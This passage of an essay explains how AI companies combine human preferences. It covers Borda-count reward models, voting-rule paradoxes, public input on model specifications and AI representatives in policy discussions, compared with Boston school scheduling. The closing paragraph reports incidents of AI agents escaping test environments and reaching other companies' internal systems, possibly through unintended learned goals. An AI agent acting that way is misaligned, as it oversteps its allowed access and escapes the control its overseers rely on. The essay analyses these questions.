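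*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with enough comparisons of people's preferences, a reward model free to give each answer any score will rank answers by their Borda count. This is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others, and is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics, which is older than AI, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

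Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to move a child to another school. Answer A firmly recommends one school, answer B compares the schools and leans toward one, and answer C only lists facts. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | **60%** |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
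| C | 40% | 0% | – | **20%** |

B gets the highest score, although most raters like A best. This may be a good result, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, and that critics fault it for rewarding blandness. Either way, using it is a choice about how to treat a minority, and a company that thinks it is only filtering out mistakes may not realize it has made that choice.

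The 60 raters could get their favorite by lying. If they all claimed B was the worst answer, A would win with a Borda count of 60 percent, ahead of C with 50 percent and B with 40 percent. As under Boston's old assignment rule, people who know how the system works can gain by misreporting their preferences. One paid rater among thousands has little influence, but an organized group of users who rate answers might have more.

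The result can also depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. If the raters see four nearly identical versions of B, each version wins only about half of its comparisons with the other three. B's Borda count falls to 58 percent, and A wins with 60 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. This can happen in practice because language models easily produce many wordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers with close neighbors, though someone still has to define what counts as close.

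Comparisons also leave out how much people care, as Boston's rescaled start-time ratings did. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant annoys each of 80 richer students by one point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 50 points. Leaving it out would win 80 percent of the comparisons, even though mentioning it would have a net benefit of 920 points. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

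If each person compares two answers only once, the result is a 50–50 split whether everyone is indifferent or half strongly prefer each answer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

The last step of training can magnify small differences in the scores. In the standard theory, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* sets how strongly the company pushes for high scores. If *β* is 10 and two answers start out equally likely, a lead of 0.2 points makes one about seven times as likely as the other. A nearly even disagreement among raters can therefore make the chatbot favor one answer very consistently.

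### Different rules, different winners

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 percent, and the model remained almost as good at identifying helpful answers. The method worked well because caution is sensible when an answer may be harmful. For the Pell Grant, the low end would reflect the richer students' annoyance, so the same caution could make the result worse.

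In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues called on AI researchers to use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. They wanted companies to decide openly whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
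| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under a different well-known voting rule. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, which leaves B on top.

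A company can use social choice theory to learn what it gives up with each of these rules, but not to determine which rule is right. Arrow's theorem, the theory's most famous result, shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions unless it lets one person decide everything.

Nash learning from human feedback, one recent alternative to a single score, trains a model so that no other way of answering would win more than half of the comparisons against it. With the 23 people above, the model would answer at random, giving B seven times in 11, A three times and C once. Each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example, A beats both other answers, so the model would always give A, even to the 40 people who dislike it most.

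Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee in favor of Nash learning. Let *η* measure how reliably raters choose the answer that benefits them more. In the worst case, the best possible average benefit exceeds what standard training achieves by a factor that grows at least in proportion to *η*. For Nash learning, the factor is about *η*/2 when *η* is large, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor from one comparison per person. Oddly, more reliable raters make the worst case worse, probably because people make mistakes mostly when they care little, so their mistakes contain information about how much they care.

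Real reward models can fall short of all these theories because they calculate scores from features that many answers share, so they can't score each answer separately. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can give the lower of two scores to the answer every rater prefers. The proofs rely on specially built cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

### Asking the public about the written rules

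Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Outsiders can discuss written rules more easily than millions of comparisons, and both companies have experimented with asking the public about theirs.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants hadn't read, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

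The 80 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training and not from the Spec.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals. They had also judged each case without weighing one principle against another, and Boston's survey on start times had the same weakness. OpenAI also focused on views that participants shared and left their disagreements, which are the hard part of combining answers, for later research.

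Anthropic used a more direct method in 2023, when it trained an experimental model on principles chosen by members of the public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles. But the public's principles governed the model's answers to everyone, including people who had opposed them. Anthropic developed the constitution it published in January 2026 more conventionally. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists company staff and several Claude models as its authors and thanks external reviewers.

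People may also want different rules for themselves than for everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a survey that asked 51 people which of two sets of principles, both drafted by algorithms, they would personally prefer and which should govern AI for the whole United States. A school district could ask both questions about timetables.

In all of these projects, the company or the researchers still make the final decision. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises attempts to gather more diverse feedback because participants contribute opinions but have no power over the finished model.

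### Sending an AI to the meeting

Discussion might produce better answers than a survey, but few people have time for it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI representatives could discuss policy on people's behalf. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind.

Researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which representatives of simulated people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended as early as possible because the representatives already agreed. They disagreed once the researchers had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Similarly, people in Boston readily accepted four goals for school start times but did not accept the timetable that weighed those goals against each other.

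In the main experiment, 746 Americans each took part in three processes, in random order, to divide a budget for AI safety.

| Process | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI interviews the person, then represents them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure appears to come from a separate questionnaire, and by the ratings in the table they closed just over half. People rated the two kinds of discussion about equally fair. But none of the three processes included other people, and satisfaction with a process doesn't show that it produced a good budget.

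A further experiment, with 5,947 discussions among simulated people's representatives, shows how unequal influence can arise. Representatives moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later in each round. Those based on Claude had more influence than those based on four other models, and those based on Mistral had less. Each person had one representative, but these differences in effect gave some people's wishes more weight than others', although nobody had chosen to do so.

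The human participants whose representatives cooperated less also liked being represented more, compared with speaking for themselves. A company that designed representatives to please their users would therefore tend to make the representatives less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each representative may speak, but they haven't tested this.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

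The objective behind Boston's school start times was explicit, at least to the people who ran the program. When the plan gave the Henderson school a 7:15 start, an analyst could have found the terms in the formula that caused it and changed them. A company can publish its rules for an AI model, but the reward model used in training learns its own way of scoring answers, and nobody can read from it how much each consideration counts, as they could from Boston's formula.

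The districts' results were also finite. Boston's plan was a list of start times for 125 schools, and families found its worst features within days, months before any bus ran. A chatbot's behavior can't be listed this way, because people can ask it anything. Halpern and colleagues point out that the ratings cover few of the possible answers, prompts and people, and that training must generalize from them to the rest. Companies can test a model on many thousands of prompts before releasing it, but somebody still has to think of the prompts that would reveal its problems.

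A school board could withdraw a plan, and voters could replace the board. AI companies can also withdraw or retrain a model, unless they have already let people download it, but the public has much less power to make them do so. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials make these decisions without political accountability. A law could dictate the rules for a model, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such rules in the United States conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

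AI companies have an easier task than school districts in one respect, because a chatbot can treat users differently, while a school can't start at both 7:30 and 8:30. OpenAI already offers some personalization and has raised the possibility of several sets of default rules. This could settle disagreements about tone or style, but it doesn't help when one user's request could harm somebody else, because the person at risk doesn't choose the settings.

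The deepest difference is that training may not give a model the objective its designers specified. Boston's program searched directly for the lowest total of the formula its designers wrote. Training adjusts a model until it does well on examples, but the model may have learned something else that also fits them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its earlier guidelines partly because Claude had trouble applying them to new situations. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's models follow the Spec much better than before but that there is "still significant room for growth".

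Some failures in 2026 were more serious. Anthis and colleagues refer to numerous incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped test environments and gained access to other companies' internal systems. It can be hard to tell whether the agents in such a case learned a goal that their developers never intended or pursued the assigned goal past a limit that nobody had written down. A better specification could fix the second problem, which is the kind of mistake that Boston and Louisville made, but agents could learn an unintended goal even if the public had agreed on every rule.
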